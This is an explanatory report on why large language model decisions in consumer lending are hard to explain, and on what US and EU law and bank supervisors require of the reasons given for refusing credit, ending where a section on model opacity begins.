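# The black-box problem in large language models, glass-box designs and the reasons for credit decisions

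## Credit decisions, language models and the meaning of "black box" and "glass box"

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lenders have begun to use these models on loan applications, mostly to handle documents and draft text, and some are testing them on tasks closer to the credit decision. People can see what goes into a language model and what comes out, but they generally cannot tell which facts in the input produced the output. This is a particular problem in lending because United States and European Union law gives many refused applicants a claim to the reasons. "Glass box" designs try to solve it by building the model so that people can inspect at least part of how it reaches an answer. Other methods leave the model unchanged and produce an explanation afterwards.

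### How a lender decides

A consumer lender starts with the application form, the applicant's credit bureau file and any records it already holds. A statistical model uses this data to estimate the risk of default, which is the chance that the applicant will fail to repay as agreed. The lender has fitted the model to past loans whose outcomes it knows. The simplest such model is a scorecard, which adds up points for each factor and compares the total with a passing score. Many lenders now use models built from decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no splits such as "more than one late payment in the past year?". Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) surveyed European banks for supervisors and report in *AI's impact on banking* that tree-based models were the main type used for credit scoring.

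Setting the passing score is a business choice. Suppose a loan earns the lender 900 if the borrower repays and costs it 8,100 if the borrower defaults. The lender breaks even when the chance of default is 10%, since 0.9 × 900 and 0.1 × 8,100 both equal 810. A cautious lender might set the passing score to approve only applicants whose chance of default is 7% or lower.

Credit decisions rarely depend on default risk alone. In *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes*, Quirini, Guerra and Mariani describe a system of the kind banks run. (Quirini works at the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena, the other two at the credit data company Experian.) Alongside the default score, the system uses an affordability check based on ratios such as debt payments to income, yes-or-no rules about the applicant's past behaviour, and an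 estimate of the profit on the loan. It then approves the application, rejects it or refers it to a human analyst. Two people with the same default score can therefore get different answers, and an accurate explanation of a refusal has to state whether the cause was the score, a rule or an unprofitable loan.

### An example applicant

A hypothetical applicant asks for a loan of 12,000 dollars or euros. The applicant earns 3,200 a month and pays 1,280 a month on debts, which is 40% of income. The applicant has made two late payments in the past year and has been in the current job for 14 months. The applicant also submits a note with the form to explain a gap in income. The lender refuses the application.

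Most of this fits easily into a scorecard. Debt payments, late payments and months in the job are numbers, and the lender can look up how many points the applicant lost for each one. The note does not fit, so either an analyst reads it or nobody does. Lenders find language models attractive for this sort of material. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, a textbook chapter on consumer lending, estimates that roughly two-thirds of the information an experienced underwriter uses is unstructured. It gives no source for the figure, which is best taken as a practitioner's impression.

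### From text to output in a language model

Suppose the lender gives a language model the whole application, note included, with an instruction to answer "approve" or "refuse".

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an identifying number. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. It may also split a figure such as 1,280, so the model does not receive the figure as a quantity the way a scorecard does.

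The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists, called hidden states, through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list, partly from the list itself and partly from the lists of earlier tokens, through a step called attention. In a model with about seven billion adjustable numbers, or weights, each list is around 4,096 numbers long. By the upper layers, the last token's list can contain traces of the income figure, the late payments and the note all at once, but none of its entries is labelled.

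From that last list the model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "refuse" has a logit of 2.0, "approve" has 1.2 and the other tokens have negligible probabilities, "refuse" gets about 69% and "approve" about 31%. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. The model generates a three-page loan memo this way, and any explanation of its own answer too.

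The 69% measures how strongly the model favours the word "refuse" as the continuation of this particular text, not credit risk. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* states that token probabilities are not probabilities of an economic event, and that a lender who wants to use them as risk estimates must calibrate them against records of which loans defaulted.

A lender can also skip the written answer and use the hidden states directly. A smaller language model condenses the applicant's note into a list of 384 or 768 numbers, and the lender feeds that list, together with income and payment history, into an ordinary tree-based model. The chapter cites gains of two to five points on a common accuracy scale, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but the evidence comes from other classification tasks in banking, so the gain in predicting default is uncertain. It is clearer that decisions become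 harder to explain, because if the 412th number tipped the decision against the applicant, the lender has no obvious words for it in a letter.

### What the terms mean

A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, traces bank supervisors' use of the phrase to 2001. That year the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a bank can have no confidence in its credit ratings if they come from a black box its own staff do not understand.

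A glass box is a model built so that people can see how specified parts of it produced an output. Other parts may remain opaque. For example, a language model might turn an applicant's note into a rating, "income stability: low", and a scorecard might then deduct points for that rating. Anyone can follow the scorecard, but they still can't see how the language model got "low" from the note, so a lender who calls the whole system transparent is overstating what people can see.

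Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no agreed definition of explainability among regulators. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. Under the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the people affected should be able to understand how a system reached its result. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A lender could satisfy the US definition with a technical file that no applicant would manage to read, and might satisfy the OECD's principles with a clear letter that an examiner could not check.

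An after-the-fact explanation is produced once an opaque model has made a decision, either by a separate method or by the model itself. One component of the system that Quirini and colleagues propose works similarly, although much of what it explains is explicit rules. The automated system makes the decision, then passes the result and supporting figures to a language model, which retrieves passages from the bank's policies and the law and writes a justification. In their example, instalments would take 33% of the applicant's income and the bank would expect to lose €640 on the loan, so the justification states that the request fails the thresholds in a numbered section of the bank's policy. If retrieval finds no adequate passage, the language model is supposed to write nothing and flag the case for a person.

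Such a text can be well sourced and still misstate the reasons for the decision. A faithful explanation names the factors the model actually used, whether or not it sounds convincing. Suppose a language model refused the example applicant largely because of how the note was worded but, when asked, wrote that debt payments at 40% of income were too high. The error is hard to notice because the 40% figure is correct and a loan officer would give the same kind of reason. The applicant might spend a year paying down debt, apply again with a similar note and get the same refusal. Requiring citations, as Quirini and colleagues do, guards against invented rules but does not establish that the figures in the text determined the score. Their paper describes the design without testing this.

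Arguments about transparency also often confuse access to a model, understanding of how it works and knowledge of why it gave a particular answer. Access means having the code and the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight language model and inspect all seven billion weights, but none is labelled "late payments". Understanding the computation means knowing what the weights do together, for instance which of them respond to a late payment and how that affects the output. Knowing the reasons for a decision means knowing, for example, that late payments and debt burden led to a particular applicant's refusal.

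A lender can have any of these without the others. A credit bureau may keep the points in its scorecard secret, so that applicants have no access, while its staff fully understand the calculation and can state the exact reasons for any result. A lender running an open-weight language model may have full access to the model but be unable to understand its calculation or state the exact reasons for a result. A lender can even have the reasons for a decision while understanding almost nothing about a model involved in it. If the lender's policy is to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 35% of income, that rule is enough to refuse the example applicant, whatever output a language model produced from the note.

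Machado (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, said in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that explainability goes beyond technical explanations and model documentation. Decision-makers have to understand what drives a model's outputs, and risk managers and auditors have to be able to challenge and review them. Machado argued that a bank does not really control a model if it cannot explain the model's behaviour in terms useful for decisions.

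### Where lenders use language models in late 2026

The public evidence is better for clerical uses than for decisions, and much of it does not separate language models from other kinds of AI.

Reading and checking documents is the most ordinary use. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the first AI agent at TD, a Canadian-American bank, gathers missing documents for mortgage applications and verifies the data. Machado lists document analysis among the main areas where European banks are deploying generative AI, which includes language models. McKinsey's survey, *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*, found that 24% of institutions had fully deployed "ad hoc" tools, which include assistants for document processing and quick questions. Errors in this work can still affect the credit decision. If a model misreads a payslip and wrongly records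 the applicant's income as 2,300, a perfectly transparent scorecard will produce a wrong result, even though its explanation of how it calculated that result is exact.

PYMNTS, a trade publication, reported in October in *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) that banks, often without updating their own rules, let AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, the internal documents in which staff set out the case for or against a loan. Its *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) covered a pilot at a Pennsylvania bank, where the usual wait is 30 to 60 days. The seven-day figure comes from the lender and measures only speed on selected loans. Both reports concern business lending, where the practice may differ from that for a 12,000 personal loan. In *US Bank, CoBank, Rocket share AI use cases at AWS event*, Crosman (2026) called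 the examples that the three companies gave at the industry event in May "more practical than transformational".

There are good descriptions of how language models are used to write refusal notices, but hardly any counts of their use. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* describes a version in which another method first ranks the reasons for the refusal, and the language model only puts them into prose that a ninth-grade student could read. The chapter therefore calls the model a "rendering engine", and the letter can be no more accurate than the ranking it is based on.

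Evidence conflicts on whether banks use generative AI to make credit decisions. The most careful source, the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), records what 13 banks told it between May and August 2025. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring, but none used generative AI for it. They gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as their reasons. By contrast, *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in which 82% said their organisations already used generative AI for decision-making and 63% said they would accept a black-box model if it performed better than an explainable one.

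The two findings are less contradictory than they look. The ECB asked about credit scoring in particular, while the later survey covered credit and risk decisions broadly, so an analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise a file might well count in the later survey as using it for a decision. More than a year also separates them, which is a long time in this field. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, took part in the later study. The ECB's sample is small and self-reported, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from it. McKinsey's survey falls in between, with no bank having fully deployed generative AI to synthesise information for credit decisions but 27% piloting it. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, gives a larger figure, with 54% of financial firms using or piloting AI in credit risk and underwriting.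 That figure covers every kind of AI, including tree-based models, so it is little help in estimating the use of language models.

Language models that refuse consumer applicants on their own are probably still rare at large European banks, and there is too little evidence to say how common they are at other lenders. American supervisors also seem to be still learning how banks use AI. According to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending.

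Human involvement is also a weaker assurance than it sounds. Most banks in the ECB's workshops described AI as supporting human decisions, with some automation of small retail loans, roughly the kind the example applicant requested. But the banks did not agree on what keeping a "human in the loop" meant. The ECB noted that at some of them, the human only explained the decision to customers who asked.

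## What reasons applicants and bank supervisors are entitled to

In the United States, a lender that refuses the example applicant must give its reasons or offer to give them, whatever kind of model it used. In the European Union, the applicant generally has to ask, but can then demand a fuller explanation. Bank supervisors need more information than applicants in either place, because they have to judge whether the reasons are true. Most of what American supervisors have published about AI models is guidance that banks do not have to follow.

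### The refusal notice in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age. It also requires them to explain "adverse action", which covers refusing an application and, with some exceptions, closing an account or worsening its terms. The details are in Regulation B, which implements the act, and in an official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance. A lender that follows the commentary in good faith has a defence against lawsuits under the act.

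Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision, according to the CFPB's commentary. If the lender refuses, it sends an adverse action notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a guide for banks' compliance staff, explains that the notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. An applicant told of this right has 60 days to request the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to provide them.

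The act requires only that the reasons be "specific". Regulation B adds that they must be the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or report that the applicant missed the passing score, even when that is true.

The CFPB's commentary on this paragraph, in comments 9(b)(2)-1 to 9(b)(2)-5, determines most of what a lender must be able to get from its model. Comment 1 sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Comment 2 requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Comment 3 lets the lender leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can give "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence" as a reason.

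Under comment 4, when a lender uses a credit scoring system, the reasons it gives may relate only to factors that the system scored. They must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car. Comment 5 lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons, as long as the results are close to those of two approved methods, which compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a group of other applicants.

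Accuracy is the hardest of these demands for a lender with a black-box model to meet. The word "accurately" appears in the commentary but not in the act, so it has slightly less legal weight than "specific". The difference is probably small in practice, because it would be hard to argue that a factor that played no part in a refusal was one of the specific reasons for it.

Suppose a scorecard took the most points off the example applicant for debt payments at 40% of income, and the next most for the two late payments. A lawful notice could list the reasons as "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", two phrases from the CFPB's sample form. The applicant would not learn how many points each factor took off or how far the debt would have to fall for approval. United States law entitles the applicant to the true causes of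 the refusal, but it does not guarantee recourse, a change the applicant can make that would lead to approval.

Few lenders rely on a single scorecard, and later comments in the same series cover mixed systems. If an application passes the scorecard and an analyst then refuses it, the reasons must come from the analyst's assessment. If the score falls between the pass and fail ranges and the analyst's assessment decides the outcome, the reasons must come from both. If a fixed rule triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name the factor in that rule. In a system like the one Quirini and colleagues describe, the lender has to know which component led to the refusal before it makes sense to rank the factors within that component.

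### The credit bureau's key factors

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) imposes a separate duty on anyone, including employers and landlords, who takes adverse action because of information in a consumer report. If a lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. The act defines these as all the relevant elements that hurt that person's score, listed in order of importance. It generally limits the list to four, with an exception for the number of recent inquiries (requests to see the person's file).

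The notice must also name the credit bureau and give its contact details. According to Federal Reserve guidance, it must state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it, and that the applicant has a right to a free copy of the report. An applicant can use that copy to find errors in the underlying data, which an explanation of the model would not reveal.

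The key factors explain the bureau's score, but the lender may have refused for a different reason. Suppose the two late payments and a short credit history lowered the example applicant's bureau score, but the lender refused because its policy excludes anyone whose debt payments exceed 35% of income. The key factors would be correct, but the applicant could spend two years repairing the score and still fail the 35% rule. The commentary on Regulation B therefore states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA, and a lender that used a bureau score has to comply with both acts.

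### Complex algorithms and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed opaque models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau concluded that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them accurately. A lender may not use a model to refuse credit if it cannot explain the refusals, and not understanding its own model is no defence.

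In a footnote to that circular, the CFPB warned that methods for explaining a model's decisions after the fact only approximate the model. A lender must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate, and the bureau thought this might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that a lender must change the CFPB's sample form or write in the real reason if the form's checklist of common reasons does not contain it. Some lenders with complex models had been tempted to tick the closest reason on the list. In one of the circular's examples, an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of its effect on income. In another, a lender cuts a customer's credit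 limit because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to disclose details such as the type of shop or the goods bought.

The same reasoning applies when a language model reads the example applicant's note. If the model passes the rating "income stability: low" to a scorecard, a lender could argue that naming "income stability" is enough, because that is the factor the scorecard scored. But if the rating was low because the applicant mentioned caring for a sick parent, "income stability" hides the actual reason, much as "projected income" hid the profession. Regulation B does not specify how far back the lender must trace the reason, but the CFPB's examples suggest that the lender must trace it at least to the fact about the applicant that made the difference.

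Neither circular is safe to cite as current guidance. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, calls the 2023 circular "now-rescinded" in its *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026). Anyone relying on either circular should first check its status in the Federal Register withdrawal notice.

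The withdrawals changed the law less than it might appear. By their own terms, the circulars imposed no legal requirements, and many of their key passages quoted Regulation B and its commentary. The commentary on the sample forms, for instance, still states that ticking the "closest identifiable factor" is not enough when the lender used a different one. The act still requires specific reasons, the regulation still requires the principal reasons, and comments 2 and 4 still require accuracy and forbid leaving out a principal reason.

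The CFPB's interpretation of how these rules apply to algorithms is gone, including the profession example and the warning about after-the-fact methods. A lender can now more easily argue that an untested explanation method is good enough or that a vague category is specific, but either argument must still be consistent with comment 2.

Enforcement has probably changed more than the rules have. Better Markets cites a winter 2025 CFPB supervisory report as finding that AI credit scoring models produced refusals that banks could not explain as the law requires. The same submission describes a campaign to cut the CFPB's funding and staff and halt its supervision. Better Markets is an advocate and uses strong language, but such a campaign would directly affect who checks the reasons banks give. The CFPB has the lead on consumer law at the largest banks, while the ordinary banking agencies enforce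 it at banks with $10 billion or less in assets.

In 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B itself. According to Better Markets, the amendments are meant to end lenders' liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group, such as Black applicants. The amendments do not appear to change the notice rules. Better Markets opposes them and would have had good reason to point out such a change, yet it treats the duty to give specific reasons as fully in force. The CFPB's website still carried the comments on specific reasons in late August 2026.

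The amendments may nevertheless make accurate notices more important. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations settled with the Massachusetts attorney general for $2.5 million, after the attorney general found that its AI underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the loan default rates of the colleges they had attended. Comment 4 requires a lender to name such a factor if it was a principal reason for a refusal, however odd it looks. An applicant who reads "default rate at your college" can then question it. If nobody can challenge the factor for its effects alone, the notice becomes one of the few ways people might discover it.

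### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data, and its rules on automated decisions apply to lending. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Lenders may still decide this way if it is necessary for entering into a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. Where a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

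Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences. Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave anyone a right to an explanation of a particular decision or only to a general description of the system.

The word "solely" in Article 22 also seemed to leave a large gap. A lender could buy a score from a credit bureau, have an employee sign the refusal and claim that a human had decided. The EU Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, which had supplied information about a person whom a lender then refused. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An applicant can therefore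 demand an explanation from the bureau.

The ruling did not specify how strong the reliance has to be. If a language model rates applications and loan officers almost always follow the rating, the lender probably cannot avoid Article 22 by citing the officers' involvement. The lender has a stronger case if an analyst reads the whole file and often disagrees with the model. The ECB found that at some banks the human only explained decisions to customers who asked, which suggests that much nominal human involvement would not take a decision outside Article 22.

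### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU Court of Justice answered the question about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked for the reasons, the bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score that indicated very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal.

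An Austrian court ruled that the company had not given her meaningful information, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they found that it had told her enough. A second court then appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could verify all this.

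The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the mechanism behind an automated decision and of the result. The company must explain, concisely and clearly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to see which of their personal data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but this addition fits the rest of the judgment.

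The court held that a company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also held that the complexity of the processing does not excuse the company from explaining. The CFPB took a similar position in 2022, but the court's reading binds the national courts, and no agency can withdraw it.

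The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, but left the Austrian court to decide whether this was sufficient in the case before it. A statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change is called a counterfactual explanation. If a 35% debt limit was the only obstacle for the example applicant, the lender could write: "We would have approved the loan if your monthly debt payments had been 1,120 or less instead of 1,280." This tells the applicant more than "excessive obligations in relation to income". It is also a stronger claim, because it is false if the applicant would then have been refused for the late payments.

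The judgment gives the applicant less help in proving that an explanation is false. The Austrian court had worried that a company could supply incorrect information if nobody could check it. The Court of Justice answered that people can use the ordinary right of access to check whether the data about them are correct. It added that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference between the good score it disclosed and the bad one behind the refusal. But it did not order the company to disclose the formula and the comparison scores that the expert wanted. A company using a scorecard could disclose everything on the expert's list in a few pages, but the equivalent of the formula for a language model with seven billion weights would be useless to the applicant.

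The court held that if a lender or credit bureau believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and under the ruling the GDPR does not allow this.

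### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

Since 20 November 2026, applicants for consumer loans have also had rights under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), known as the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Because it omits the word "solely", the applicant does not have to show that human involvement was a formality. If a language model summarises the example applicant's file and an analyst then decides, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply, but Article 18(8) very likely does.

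The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Under Article 18(9), the lender must tell the applicant about a rejection without delay. If automated processing played a part, the lender must also inform the applicant of this, of the right to a human assessment and of how to contest the decision. Article 18 does not require the rejection itself to list the principal reasons, but a European applicant can get them by asking. An American notice must either list the principal reasons or offer to provide them on request.

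Article 18 also limits what a lender may consider. The assessment must be based on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The lender may not use social networks as an outside source, or use the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health data. These limits particularly affect free text. If the example applicant's note explains the gap in income by an illness, a language model that processes the whole note also processes health data, even if the lender did not intend it to. An accurate explanation might then reveal that the lender used something it should not have. Because the directive works through national laws, details may vary between member states.

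Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores are high-risk, except for those that detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must document them, manage their risks, make them log events automatically and design them for human oversight. Lenders' duties include keeping the logs and telling applicants that a high-risk system is involved. These records would allow an examiner to reconstruct a refusal months later.

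Most of this is not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027.

Under Article 86 of the act, a person adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output has a right to an explanation from whoever used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and it is unclear whether it already affects lenders. An applicant could argue that it applies now because credit scoring is on the act's list, but a lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed chapter applies. The dispute may not matter much to the example applicant,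 since Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive largely do.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Supervisors want to know whether a bank's models could cause it losses and whether the bank is obeying the law. From 2011 the main American guidance on the risk of losses from models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced it with new guidance. The Federal Reserve issued this as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

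The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to that letter, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models. It recommends that independent experts be able to challenge a model, and that the bank test the model against real outcomes and keep an inventory and adequate documentation. It mentions explanation only briefly, listing "interpretability measures" among the practical options for checking the design of models whose theory is hard to evaluate. If a vendor keeps its model's code secret, the bank should still understand the model's design, data and performance.

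The guidance is advisory, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against a bank if poor management of its models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to determine the controls for these systems through their general risk management.

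In the example applicant's file, the guidance covers a tree-based model that estimates the risk of default. It does not cover the 35% debt rule, because a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it is not a "model" under the guidance. It also does not cover a language model that writes a rating of the applicant's note. The guidance does not define generative AI, so it is uncertain whether it covers a smaller language model that only turns the note into numbers for the tree-based model.

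Better Markets wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion. It argues that they exempted the least understood systems because of qualities, such as novelty and complexity, that SR 11-7 had treated as raising the risk. The new guidance itself states that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity, which makes the exclusion awkward to defend as a judgement about risk. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, offers a better defence. It argues that SR 11-7 suited deterministic statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models slowed careful deployment. The piece supports removing SR 11-7 for these systems but objects that the agencies put nothing in its place. Examiners will still want to know how a bank tests its language models, and the bank now has to work out the answer by itself.

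In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. The bulletin also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models, including its appendix on compliance. In the spring, the OCC published a risk report that named "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

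On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework for its examiners. The title follows an executive order of that autumn, and the term covers what earlier documents called artificial intelligence, so the framework applies to quite ordinary systems. It covers credit decisions, and the OCC intends it mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Its sixteen components include human oversight, testing, compliance, and documentation and auditability.

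The framework's main idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. By that standard, a language model that can refuse a 12,000 loan would warrant more scrutiny than a much larger one that only drafts internal memos. Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability among the factors that could affect how risky a use is. But the framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document even to assess themselves.

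On 23 November, Better Markets objected that the framework does not address the risk that AI models will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and that it leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's AI work, asked how a bank can call its processes credible if it cannot explain why a model refused someone. A colleague, Phillip Basil, added that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

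According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC holds that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations and may help the bank meet them. The framework's compliance component also acknowledges that complexity and opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation.

The two sides disagree less about the law than about what an examiner should do with it. The OCC is right that a national bank owes the example applicant the same specific and accurate reasons as before. Better Markets has a point that restating this duty does not help an examiner check whether the reasons are true. An examiner could confirm that the notice lists plausible factors and do nothing further. The published summary does not call for comparing the stated reasons with the model's behaviour, although the components on testing and auditability leave room for an examiner to do so. Basil's complaint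 about boards is harder to assess, because the framework discusses their role, but only in terms of what they "may" do.

### Five requirements for a reason

Together, the texts support five requirements for a good explanation of a refusal, some more strongly than others, though no law lists all five. The reasons must be specific, be accurate, cover the main factors, be clear enough to challenge, and be checkable by a supervisor.

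| Requirement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | ECOA; Regulation B, section 1002.9(b)(2) | GDPR Article 15(1)(h), as read in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
| Accurate | Comment 9(b)(2)-2 | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: the procedure and principles "actually applied" |
| Complete as to the main factors | Comment 9(b)(2)-4; for bureau scores, the FCRA's key factors | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: which personal data the company used; AI Act Article 86: the main elements of the decision |
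| Understandable enough to challenge | Limited support in comment 9(b)(2)-1 | GDPR Articles 12(1) and 22(3); Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8) |
| Checkable by a supervisor | Regulation B's record-keeping rule; SR 26-2 and the OCC framework as non-binding guidance | GDPR Article 58; Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(4); AI Act records from December 2027 |

Accuracy here means faithfulness, and a lender can be accurate without being complete. If debt payments and the wording of the note each accounted for about half of a refusal, a notice that mentions only the debt is accurate, but comment 4 forbids it. The lender has to give only the main factors, however, which is a practical problem when a model gives many inputs a little weight each. With a thousand such inputs, four reasons may account for only a small part of the refusal, and the lender has to decide whether anything in the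 model counts as principal.

The requirement that applicants be able to understand and challenge the reasons comes mainly from European law. Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor mattered, and the closest its commentary comes to a readability standard is its advice against giving more than four reasons. The CFPB has described the notices as a way for consumers to improve their credit and correct mistakes, which assumes that consumers understand them. Whether lawful explanations help applicants is disputed. The EU texts link the explanation directly to the right to contest the decision, so a reason the example applicant cannot challenge, such as "your profile matched a higher-risk segment", would not be enough.

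The requirement that reasons be checkable has to be inferred from the rules more than the other requirements do. Regulation B makes lenders keep an application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months in most consumer cases. The Consumer Credit Directive makes them document their assessment procedures and the information they relied on, and GDPR Article 58 lets data protection authorities obtain whatever they need for their work. None of these rules plainly requires a lender to be able to rerun a past decision. Better Markets has proposed something close, that lenders keep the inputs, model versions and decision records needed to reconstruct any individual decision. With a language model, the lender would also have to keep the exact instructions and the settings for choosing tokens, because a model that draws its answer at random can refuse an application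 on one run and approve it on the next.

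## What makes a large language model opaque

A lender can keep a record of every input, setting and model version used in refusing credit and still not know why the language model produced that result. Most of the difficulty is technical and comes from how these models learn and calculate, and the companies that build them face it too. The rest is commercial, because many providers keep their models secret.

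### Nobody wrote the rules

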